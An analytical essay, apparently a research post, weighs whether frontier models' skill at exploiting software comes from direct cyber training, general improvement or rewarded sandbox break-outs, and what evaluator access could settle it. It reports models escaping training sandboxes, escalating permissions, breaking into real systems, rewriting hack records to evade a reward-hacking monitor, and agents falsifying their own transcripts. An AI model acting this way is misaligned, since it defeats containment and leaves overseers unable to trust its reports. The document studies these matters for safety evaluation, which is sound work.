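| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic later said that it had avoided training the model on cyber tasks | Full exploit in 8.8% of Firefox trials |
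| Claude Sonnet 5 | "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities" | Weaker than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks" | Close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, well behind at exploiting them |

The Firefox results come from runs without the safeguards that block hacking requests in Anthropic's products. With the safeguards on, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored zero, so those scores don't measure what the models can do.

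When Anthropic released Opus 5, it contrasted the model with Mythos 5, which is better at hacking. The contrast may suggest that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks, but it doesn't confirm this.

### A model trained directly to find flaws

The plainest statement is in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The new model scored 77.6% on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. That looks like a clear return on the training, but the fuller results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) are mixed:

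| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs, success within 12 attempts | Level | Level |
| Attacks on web applications (CVE-Bench) | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated network attacks, OpenAI's own | 53% | 80% |
| Network attacks, tested by Irregular | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, tested by Irregular | 75% | 72% |
| Evading defences, tested by Irregular | 52% | 53% |

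Irregular, an outside security company, has a test of finding and exploiting flaws that is the closest match to what OpenAI says it trained. The new model scored slightly lower on it than its predecessor. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI says had no such training, scored 80%. Irregular used its own scaffold for at least one of the older models and OpenAI's Codex software for the new one, so a difference of a few points means little.

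The two CTF results may be compatible. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts the model was given when it scored 77.6%. If it was given only one, training may have made it more reliable on challenges that its predecessor could already solve in 12 tries. Repeated sampling showed the same pattern in many of the mathematics experiments.

The largest gain was in simulated network attacks, where a model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. It failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed, but OpenAI had since closed an unintended route through that scenario. A split at least as uneven as five to one is not very unusual, since six tosses of a fair coin produce one about 22% of the time. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine scenarios, one more than GPT-5.2-Codex.

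Some individual improvements are more persuasive than the count. In one scenario, earlier models succeeded only when the testers supplied exact memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex found the way in and built the exploit without them. Another scenario required the model to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection, which took patience and repeated probing more than security knowledge.

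The model had also become much better at operating a computer. Its score rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and from 38.2% to 64.7% on OSWorld, a test of general computer use. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, barely changed, from 56.4% to 56.8%. Better computer use could account for much of the gain in long network attacks, so little of that gain can be clearly attributed to the cyber training.

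Models also had useful skill at finding flaws before developers trained them for it directly. OpenAI describes how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer, used the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding agents to study a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. He first asked the model to identify the flaw from its fix. When that didn't work, he switched to many rounds of prompting. This work uncovered three more flaws, which the React team published in December 2025.

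OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much cyber training GPT-5.3-Codex received or what it involved. The results make it unlikely that direct training on finding flaws, however small the amount, always produces a leap like Mythos Preview's. They don't show what a larger training programme, or one aimed at exploiting flaws, would do.

### Finding and exploiting come apart

Anthropic's models allow a closer comparison, because the company ran several of them on the same tests. In the Firefox test, each model made 250 attempts to turn known crashes into exploits. Anthropic gave half marks for partial control over the program and full marks for a working exploit. Dividing the second rate by the first shows how often a model that got partway went on to finish:

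| Model | At least partial control | Full exploit | Partial successes that became full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 got partway through exploitation nearly as often as Mythos Preview but seldom finished. Most of Mythos Preview's advantage, whatever its cause, came in the last stage.

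Many of the 250 attempts covered the same problems. Almost every successful Mythos Preview run in the original test used the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from, so the 82% may largely reflect how well it handled those two. However, Anthropic found that across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview could use four different flaws to take control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

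Full exploits rose from about 3 in 250 with Opus 4.7 to 22 with Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks when it trained the later model. Better general ability could explain the gain, but Anthropic had also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking ability, so some of the gain may have come from not repeating this. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without those efforts would show whether they worked, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

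A harder test requires the model to find the flaw as well. Anthropic built it from about 830 entry points into programs in OSS-Fuzz, the flaw-testing service that Xiaomi's developers used for training. The model receives an entry point but no clue about what is wrong, and it earns more for each step from a simple crash towards full control of the program. Anthropic published the results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in May, and Quartz (2026) reported those for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in July:

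| Model | Found a flaw | Reached full control |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% of targets | 0 targets |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 |

Anthropic may have changed the test between May and July, but the two Mythos models scored so similarly that a large change seems unlikely.

The most useful comparison here is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks in training both, yet Opus 5 found a flaw in twice the share of targets that Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5's cyber skill probably reflects general improvement. The comparison is good evidence of this for finding flaws, which relies heavily on the close code reading that ordinary programming teaches.

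Anthropic gives nearly the same explanation for Sonnet 5's cyber skill, but ranks the model below Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Models whose developer reports no targeted cyber training therefore range from weak to nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, so general ability must make a large difference.

Opus 5 doesn't match the Mythos models at exploitation. Four successes against thirteen is a small sample, and if the two models were equally likely to succeed, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. But Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, a later version at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure exploitation.

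It is uncertain, for several reasons, whether general coding skill teaches a model to find flaws and only cyber training teaches it to exploit them.

The models may have nearly tied at finding flaws partly because the test has a ceiling. If no current model can find anything in about a fifth of the targets, every strong model will score about 80%, even if some are better than others at finding flaws. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all scored within four points of one another, which is consistent with a ceiling.

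Model size may matter too, since a larger model might retain more information about rarely documented defences, or keep track of more details over a long attack, without any extra cyber training. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, a sister model of Mythos 5, according to thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 5*. The lower price suggests that Opus 5 is smaller but doesn't establish it, because companies also set prices for other reasons.

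Mythos 5 and Opus 5 may also differ in the mix of environments used in the rest of their training. In its investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic notes that it trained an early version of Opus 4.6 on a significantly different mix of environments from its later models. Longer practice at debugging low-level programs, for instance, could help a model with exploitation even though it would not usually be classed as a cyber task.

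Anthropic rates Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, but the two models differ at exploitation. General ability is therefore not enough to explain the gap, unless it includes something that broad tests miss. Some narrower difference must separate the models, and it could be knowledge, size or practice.

### What counts as a cyber task

Anthropic could remove attack exercises and still train a model to repair memory errors, write tests that crash programs or review code for unsafe input. Each of these teaches part of what an attacker needs. Anthropic hasn't published a definition of "cyber tasks", so readers can't tell from its statements which training tasks it counted.

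Different wordings also rule out different kinds of training. If a training mix contained ten million tasks, including 5,000 in which the model repaired a known security flaw, the developer could hardly claim to have avoided cyber tasks. It could more easily claim that the model was "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", the phrase Anthropic uses in Opus 5's system card, because the repairs would be a tiny part of a general mix. It could truthfully say that it had avoided *offensive* cyber tasks.

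SecurityWeek used that last version, reporting that Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 directly on "offensive cyber tasks". The word "offensive" isn't in Anthropic's own sentence, and adding it weakens the claim by allowing for training on defensive exercises. The DeepLearning.AI news item quoted at the start instead strengthened the Mythos Preview statement, claiming that the model had no training on security-related tasks. A researcher who relied on the two news reports would conclude that Mythos Preview had less security training than Opus 5, whereas Anthropic's own statements suggest, if anything, that it had more.

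The difference between "did not explicitly train" and "intentionally avoided" matters for explaining Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Avoiding cyber tasks can explain why Opus 4.8 fell behind Mythos Preview only if Mythos Preview's training included some. Otherwise, the gap must have another cause, such as size. Both statements would be true if Mythos Preview's standard training mix happened to contain security exercises, and Anthropic could settle the matter by saying whether it did.

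### General improvement as the cause

Mythos Preview's broad improvement lends some support to Anthropic's by-product explanation. Anthropic combines its internal benchmarks into a single index of general capability, and around the time of this model the index began rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the calculation places the turning point. The company attributes the gains it can identify to particular advances by its human researchers, which it has not described publicly. Something was therefore improving the model's general capability at the right time, but outsiders can't tell how much it contributed to the model's hacking ability.

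A modest gain at each step can also greatly raise the success rate on a long task, because the steps' success rates multiply, as in the earlier example of a ten-step attack. The Firefox results would look much the same if Mythos Preview were simply better at finishing long tasks.

Results on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, also fit this account. Cheng and colleagues gave models 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, and measured how much simulated money each model could steal within eight attempts. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, and was the only one to exploit all 12. But it continued a steep trend, in which the amounts taken by Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 had been doubling about every 0.7 months. The measure is rough, because a few valuable contracts account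 for most of the money.

Opus 5 doesn't rival Mythos 5 at exploitation, which is evidence against Anthropic's explanation that this ability was a by-product of better coding and reasoning. If those improvements had been enough, a later model that rivals Mythos 5 in many other areas should rival it here too. The explanation could still hold if the Mythos models are much larger, or if exploitation depends on endurance that other tests don't measure. But it would then be a claim about a particular kind of general ability, and Anthropic hasn't shown that this ability produced the exploits.

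### Direct training as the cause

The opposing hypothesis is that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview to attack software, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The case made in April rested mainly on the model's scores, which rose enormously in hacking, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. The reasoning was that a larger pretraining run usually improves all areas moderately, whereas an unusually large gain in one subject usually comes from training on that subject. Competition mathematics and programming had both shown such gains in the previous year, after developers built training environments for them.

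Anthropic was also well placed to train its models to hack. It had been testing their hacking ability for safety reasons, so it already had exercises that a program could grade, and it could have turned these into training environments with little extra work. The models' programming skill would have let them succeed often enough for RLVR to start working.

Opus 5 is the best evidence to appear since. Anthropic says it left cyber tasks out of training, and the model fell behind where specialised practice would matter most. The commentary by thezvi attributes part of the exploitation gap to this decision. Attributing only part of it is sensible, because the models also differ in other ways.

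A general improvement can also produce a spike in one subject's scores if that subject has longer tasks than the others, which weakens the spike as evidence of direct training. The size of the spike also depends on the test. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 was modest at reproducing flaws on CyberGym but about tenfold at developing exploits on ExploitGym. Either direct training or longer tasks could explain that difference.

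OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly on finding flaws and saw no comparable leap, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. A supporter could reasonably reply that OpenAI trained the wrong skill, since Mythos Preview stood out at exploiting flaws, but this narrower hypothesis goes beyond the evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic has shown that the company gave the model practice at exploiting flaws, and Anthropic has said publicly that it did not deliberately train the model for these abilities.

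### Break-outs that training rewarded

The third explanation is that Mythos Preview learned to hack by escaping the restrictions on its training environments. This would be compatible with what Anthropic has said it intended.

The estimate of roughly 10,000 successful break-outs given at the start is Anthropic's reported success rate multiplied by a number of rollouts extrapolated from public data (10^8 × 0.01% = 10^4). Anthropic also reports attempts in about 0.05% of episodes, which would mean about 50,000 attempts, one in five of them successful. The rates come from a review of several hundred thousand transcripts, so they are fairly precise. If Anthropic sampled 300,000, for example, it would have seen about 30 successful break-outs, and the true rate would probably lie between 0.007% and 0.014%. The number of rollouts is less certain. With 10 million, there would be 1,000 break-outs,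 and with a billion, 100,000.

Anthropic's figures make the larger numbers plausible. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from reinforcement learning, evaluations and other sources for signs that its models had reached the internet. The transcripts came from more than one model and not only from training, so they show only that Anthropic handles transcripts on this scale.

Ten thousand successful break-outs could teach a model something. In Muzsai and colleagues' code-breaking experiment, a small model's success rate tripled after only about 8,000 attempts, most of them failures. But those attempts were all at one kind of problem, while the break-outs would have been scattered among a hundred million other episodes.

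The model might have learned more from the escalations, because there were more of them and they were probably more varied. According to the argument, Anthropic would have blocked any widely useful trick it noticed, so repeated success would have required new ones. Anthropic does describe several kinds of escalation, and says that instructions to avoid such actions did not always work.

An Anthropic employee replied that it was misleading to describe this behaviour as hacking the company. To Anthropic's knowledge, the model had reached the internet from sandboxes meant to restrict it and had gained extra permissions inside them, but had never run code on the company's systems outside the sandboxes. The author changed the wording but kept the argument, since the model had still defeated a control meant to contain it.

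The correction narrows what the model could have practised. Getting around a network filter is a different skill from turning a memory error in a browser into control of the machine. Anthropic reports that outside testers found an early version of Mythos Preview very good at escaping sandboxes through known flaws and configuration mistakes, but that it found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Practice in poorly secured training environments could easily explain those escapes, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the Firefox exploits.

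Some evidence also supports the objection that the model may have repeated one trick and learned little from it. Anthropic says that "the technique" for reaching the internet in training matched one that the model used in a separate safety test. Anthropic hasn't published how many different methods training rewarded, which is the figure that matters.

Anthropic has also not published the rates for each phase of training, and a total of 10,000 break-outs is consistent with very different histories. The rate might have stayed at 0.01% throughout, which would suggest that rewards were not making the behaviour more common, or that Anthropic was closing gaps as fast as the model found them. Or the model might never have broken out in the first nine-tenths of training and then done so in 0.1% of episodes in the last tenth, which would look much more like learning. The low overall rate is also hard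 to explain, because internet access would be useful in many tasks and RLVR should strengthen whatever works.

Anthropic can measure such trends. When it investigated the real-world break-ins, it looked for a different problem, the models' habit of explaining away evidence that their actions were real. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it concluded that the environments were probably not directly rewarding the habit. Analyzing break-outs and escalations in the same way would test the central claim here.

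Even a rising rate might mean only that the model had become more willing to break out. Willingness and ability can change separately, as later models show. In a simulated version of one incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 30%, though Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 circumvents restrictions in internal use about as often as Mythos 5, though it is much worse at exploitation. Neither result rules out that rewarded break-outs once taught both willingness and ability, but frequent break-outs are evidently not enough to make a model good at exploits.

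The evidence therefore best supports the sandbox explanation as a partial cause of one skill, getting past weak or badly configured restrictions. OpenAI found that rewarded break-outs probably encouraged the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, which makes the mechanism more credible, but the measurement for Mythos Preview is still missing.

### What open models can show

The argument for direct training came with the forecast, mentioned at the start, that developers could bring existing open models close to Mythos Preview's level within about a year. The forecast period ends in April 2027.

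Open models have made progress on reproducing flaws, which is easier than exploiting them. The *CyberFactory* training brought an open Qwen 3.5 model to 58.1% on CyberGym, still behind Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The test conditions differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. CyberGym only tests reproducing flaws, while the forecast concerns a model whose main advantage is in exploiting them. A fair test would use ExploitGym or ExploitBench, with the same time limit and a comparable scaffold for each model.

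If an open model matched Mythos Preview on those tests by April, the forecast would be correct, but this would not show how Anthropic's model got its skill. Open models tend to match closed ones after a delay on all sorts of tasks. If the usual delay were eight months, they would match Mythos Preview before the deadline whether its skill came from direct training, general improvement or accidental rewards.

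The open developer might also have trained on successful sessions from a stronger model, as the CTF-Dojo researchers did, and copied methods that Mythos Preview or a similar model had worked out. Anthropic did not have that option. Catching up this way would be evidence of how fast a skill can spread, but almost no evidence of where it started. If a developer succeeded with direct RLVR alone, that would show that such training is sufficient for the skill, but not that Anthropic used it.

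The forecast specified existing open models, so its outcome could provide real evidence. If a model already available in April 2026 reached Mythos Preview's level through cyber training, without copying from a stronger model, then reaching that level would require neither a pretraining breakthrough nor an exceptionally large model. A new and much larger open model reaching the same level would not settle whether either was necessary. To separate the causes, its developer would need to publish two versions that differ only in their cyber training and test both on exploitation.

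Failure by April 2027 would also be ambiguous, because open developers might have lacked the computing power to train for long enough, decided such a model was too dangerous to release, or worked on something else.

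## What each level of access lets an evaluator establish

More access would rule out some of the explanations that a comparison of released models leaves open:

| Access | Tests it permits | Strongest conclusion | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Repeated attempts, altered tasks, different tools and budgets | The model can do the task under stated conditions and did not just recite a known answer | Any stage of training could have taught the skill |
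| Fine-tuning | Light training on a few examples, with equal training on unrelated tasks as a control | A model that had failed already had most of the skill | The examples supplied a missing step |
| Earlier checkpoints | Many attempts by the version saved just before the suspected training | The skill was latent in that version, or its success rate there was below a stated bound | Something else in the later training made the difference |
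| Weights of both versions | Finding, removing and adding internal features | The earlier version already had a feature that the finished model relies on | The earlier version could not use the feature, or the skill also needs others |
| Training data and logs | Searching for leaked answers, tracing influence, counting rewarded break-outs | The model practised the skill and improved while it did so | It would have improved anyway through other training |
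| Power to retrain | Removing the suspected data, with matched controls and repeated runs | Without that data, success falls by a measured amount | Other data could have taught the same skill, or a small run may not predict a large one |

An evaluator may get these kinds of access in a different order. Anyone can download and fine-tune gpt-oss, for example, but OpenAI hasn't released its training data.

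Training logs may not show what caused a capability to improve. Suppose a model's success at writing exploits rises from 5% to 60% during a phase of training that includes 20,000 exploit exercises and two million programming tasks. The logs are consistent with either having caused the rise. The developer would have to repeat the phase without the exercises to find out how much they contributed.

### How much a checkpoint can change the answer

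An invented example shows what an evaluator gains from an earlier checkpoint. The evaluator starts by assigning each of the three origins a probability of one third. The current model then solves a hacking task at once in a fresh session without notes. A checkpoint saved just before the model's security exercises also solves it within 500 tries.

The evaluator now has to estimate how likely these results would be under each origin. If the exercises taught the skill, the current model would probably succeed at once (0.9), but the checkpoint would probably fail (0.1). If the skill was latent, the checkpoint would probably succeed within 500 tries (0.8), and the current model might or might not succeed immediately (0.6). If the model has to work out the solution during each attempt, immediate success is unlikely (0.1), though one of the checkpoint's 500 tries might get there (0.3). Multiplying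 the two likelihoods for each origin gives:

trained in: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

discovered at inference: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

latent: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

These sum to 0.60, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 15%, 5% and 80%. Other results or assumptions would change them considerably:

| What the evaluator knows or assumes | Trained in | Discovered at inference | Latent | Latent, then made reliable by training |
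|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current model's result | 56% | 6% | 38% | not considered |
| The checkpoint also succeeds | 15% | 5% | 80% | not considered |
| The checkpoint fails all 500 tries | 81% | 7% | 12% | not considered |
| The checkpoint succeeds, but had already done some of the exercises | 51% | 3% | 46% | not considered |
| The checkpoint succeeds, and a mixed origin is possible | 7% | 2% | 36% | 55% |

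If the evaluator had only been able to query the model, they would have thought the skill most likely came from training. The checkpoint succeeded, which makes it much more likely that the skill was latent. If it had failed, training would have seemed an even more likely origin.

The checkpoint's date also matters. If the developer saved it after the model had done some of the exercises, it could succeed even if the exercises taught the skill. Raising the likelihood of success in that case from 0.1 to 0.6 makes training the slightly more probable explanation again.

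The basic calculation also assumes that a skill has only one origin, but a skill can be latent and still owe its reliability to training. If the evaluator adds this mixed origin and gives all four origins equal starting probabilities, the mixed origin becomes the most probable explanation, because both results are likely under it (0.8 and 0.9).

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, for a given origin, one result doesn't make the other more likely. A leaked solution in the pretraining data would break this assumption because both versions could reproduce it, and the evaluator would count one leak as two independent pieces of evidence.

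### The records a developer would need

A developer could answer the question for its own model far better than any outsider, but only if it had kept the right records:

- An inventory of training environments with cyber content. It should include defensive work, such as repairing memory errors, and give the number of attempts the model made in each environment and when it made them.
- The rates of rewarded breaches in each phase of training. The developer should count attempts as well as successes, note how many different methods the model used, and record whether it kept the resulting changes to the weights.
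- Checkpoints saved before and after each major change to the training mix, with clean copies of the environments and scaffolds from that time.
- Small comparison runs without the suspected data, in which ordinary programming tasks replace the cyber exercises.

A long list of exploit exercises in the inventory would make deliberate training more plausible, while a breach rate that rose during training would support accidental reward. If there were few exercises and the breach rate was low, the by-product explanation would look stronger. The comparison runs would test whether any of this practice affected the model's hacking ability, at least over a short stretch of training.

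### What Anthropic monitors

Anthropic describes how it monitors training in *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its report on the risk that Mythos Preview will act against its developer's intentions. Before training, the company checks its environments for opportunities for reward hacking and rewards that don't match the instructions. This check found many problems, which Anthropic fixed, but it also missed some. The company hasn't measured how effective the check is.

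During training, a monitoring system reviews the model's attempts. Anthropic tested a key component of this system on realistic examples of reward hacking. For about 90% of the hacks, the component flagged the behavior often enough that Anthropic would have rated the problem as severe. It was unreliable when the model completed only the part of a task that would earn marks, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it.

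The researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of hacks to make them harder to detect. After a single rewrite, all of them still raised enough alarms to count as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% no longer did. Anthropic considers this an unrealistically hard test, because it doesn't train its models to evade the monitor.

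An evaluator can't use these figures to correct the reported rate of sandbox break-outs for cases the monitoring missed. The 90% refers to the hacks Anthropic tested, not to training episodes, so dividing the break-out rate by 0.9 would be a mistake. The monitoring also flags misbehaviour rather than learning, so it would have nothing to flag if the model properly completed an exercise in exploiting a flaw. Even a perfect monitor would therefore reveal little about deliberate training or by-products, though it could help test the accidental-reward explanation.

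Anthropic probably has more informative records. It found that a technical error had given the programs that calculate rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. It traced the error to three parts of its training mix: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science, engineering and mathematics environments. A developer that can sort episodes this way could probably also calculate the share that came from environments with cyber content.

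The monitoring sections don't give that share or list the cyber environments. Anthropic redacted parts of those sections to protect its intellectual property, but it made the full text available to its technical staff and said some outside reviewers would also get it.

The report also shows why figures for each phase of training matter. After using an early version of Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic added environments that tempted the model to escalate its access or go beyond its task, and penalised it for doing so. An average over the whole run could hide a rise before this change and a fall after it.

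Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits that use confidential information, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. An auditor studying hacking ability would want at least some independent check of the logs, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

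### Working with a stand-in model

An outsider who can't open the finished model might train a smaller one on the same data and trace the skill there. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested when the smaller model gives useful influence scores in five situations. In two, the outsider knows the target's general network type, either with or without the ability to query it. In the other three, the outsider can only query the target, has no access at all, or knows its full design but can't afford to train it.

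Knowing the type of network made the biggest difference. A stand-in of the same type approximated the target's scores well even when the two differed in capacity. Randomly chosen stand-ins of another type failed, even when the researchers trained them to imitate the target's answers. The need to know the type may be manageable for commercial language models, because nearly all of them use some form of the transformer design.

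Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has all the training data, and note that losing access to it would harm attribution more than losing access to the model. Without the data, an outsider can try to infer from a model's answers whether it trained on a particular document, but this wouldn't show how much the document contributed to a skill.

A smaller stand-in may also never learn to write exploits. An evaluator could still find out which documents help it predict existing exploits, which might suggest what kinds of text to examine in a larger experiment. But Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models improved on this kind of prediction measure during periods when they solved hardly any more problems, so the documents that help a small model predict an exploit may not be the ones that teach a large model to write one.

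Zhang and colleagues also got informative scores from networks that had received no training. This could let attribution use much less computation, but it is also a reason for caution when using the scores to infer where a skill came from. An untrained network has no skills, so its scores can't depend on how the target model learned one and must reflect other things, such as similarities between the training examples and the test. Zhang and colleagues add that the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the usual check on such methods, can't measure how well they explain one particular checkpoint, which is what an investigation of a released model would need.

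### What outsiders can see now

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord with other developers. The accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

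Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators start with less access and need permission to publish.

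This access could extend to the records of cyber training, but METR's first publications about Anthropic that autumn addressed other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report and was written under older terms that let Anthropic block publication. METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation that covered several unreleased models, including one from 2022. Anthropic therefore keeps at least some information about unreleased models, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare versions.

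Publishing such a comparison could be difficult. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. Details of the exercises that make a model good at exploitation would fit that description, and some could also help attackers. METR might therefore learn where a hacking skill came from but be able to publish only its conclusion.

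More direct evidence might come from METR, which is investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. This could show whether training rewarded break-outs, but not whether the rewards improved the model's skill.

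OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. It said they would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These can include checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. The detailed terms, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces at length, give two of the organisations access that could help to trace a skill:

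| Assessor | What it will examine | Access relevant to a skill's origin |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints the assessors can sample, rollouts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training |
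| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and test results |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, without a precise public definition |

METR's access comes closest to what an investigation of hacking ability would need. If the chosen training run included hacking tasks, METR could test several checkpoints to see when the model began to succeed, then search the rollouts for earlier practice. But METR agreed to study misaligned behaviour, and the published terms include no right to retrain a model without part of its data.

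Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a model had practised writing exploits, Apollo would need to find evidence in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

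Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Having the training code would make small comparison runs much more practical, though evaluators would still need the data and enough computing power.

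Government institutes have mostly tested finished or nearly finished systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and later found two security flaws in it. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute received versions of OpenAI's systems with some safeguards removed, to test for biological misuse. Removing safeguards helps evaluators tell whether a model is refusing a task or can't do it, but doesn't show how the model learned something.

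OpenAI also says it has supported outside tests of "early model checkpoints" since GPT-4, and that outside assessments of GPT-5 covered offensive cybersecurity. "Early" means before release, so such a checkpoint may already have had all the cyber training in question.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documentation that regulators can request. The public summary is unlikely to settle where a hacking skill came from, because a developer can describe its data sources accurately without naming the skills they teach. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which lists public web pages, data from other companies and paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and data that Anthropic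 generated itself. Security exercises could belong to several of these categories. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its own attempts, which a list of sources could omit even if they contributed most to the skill.

The Act has further rules on large-scale "systemic" risks from the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces such risks in models it has deployed. This kind of assessment can show that a model is dangerously good at hacking without showing why. Regulators could ask for more detail about training, but none of the published terms for outside evaluators or government institutes call for investigating where hacking ability came from.
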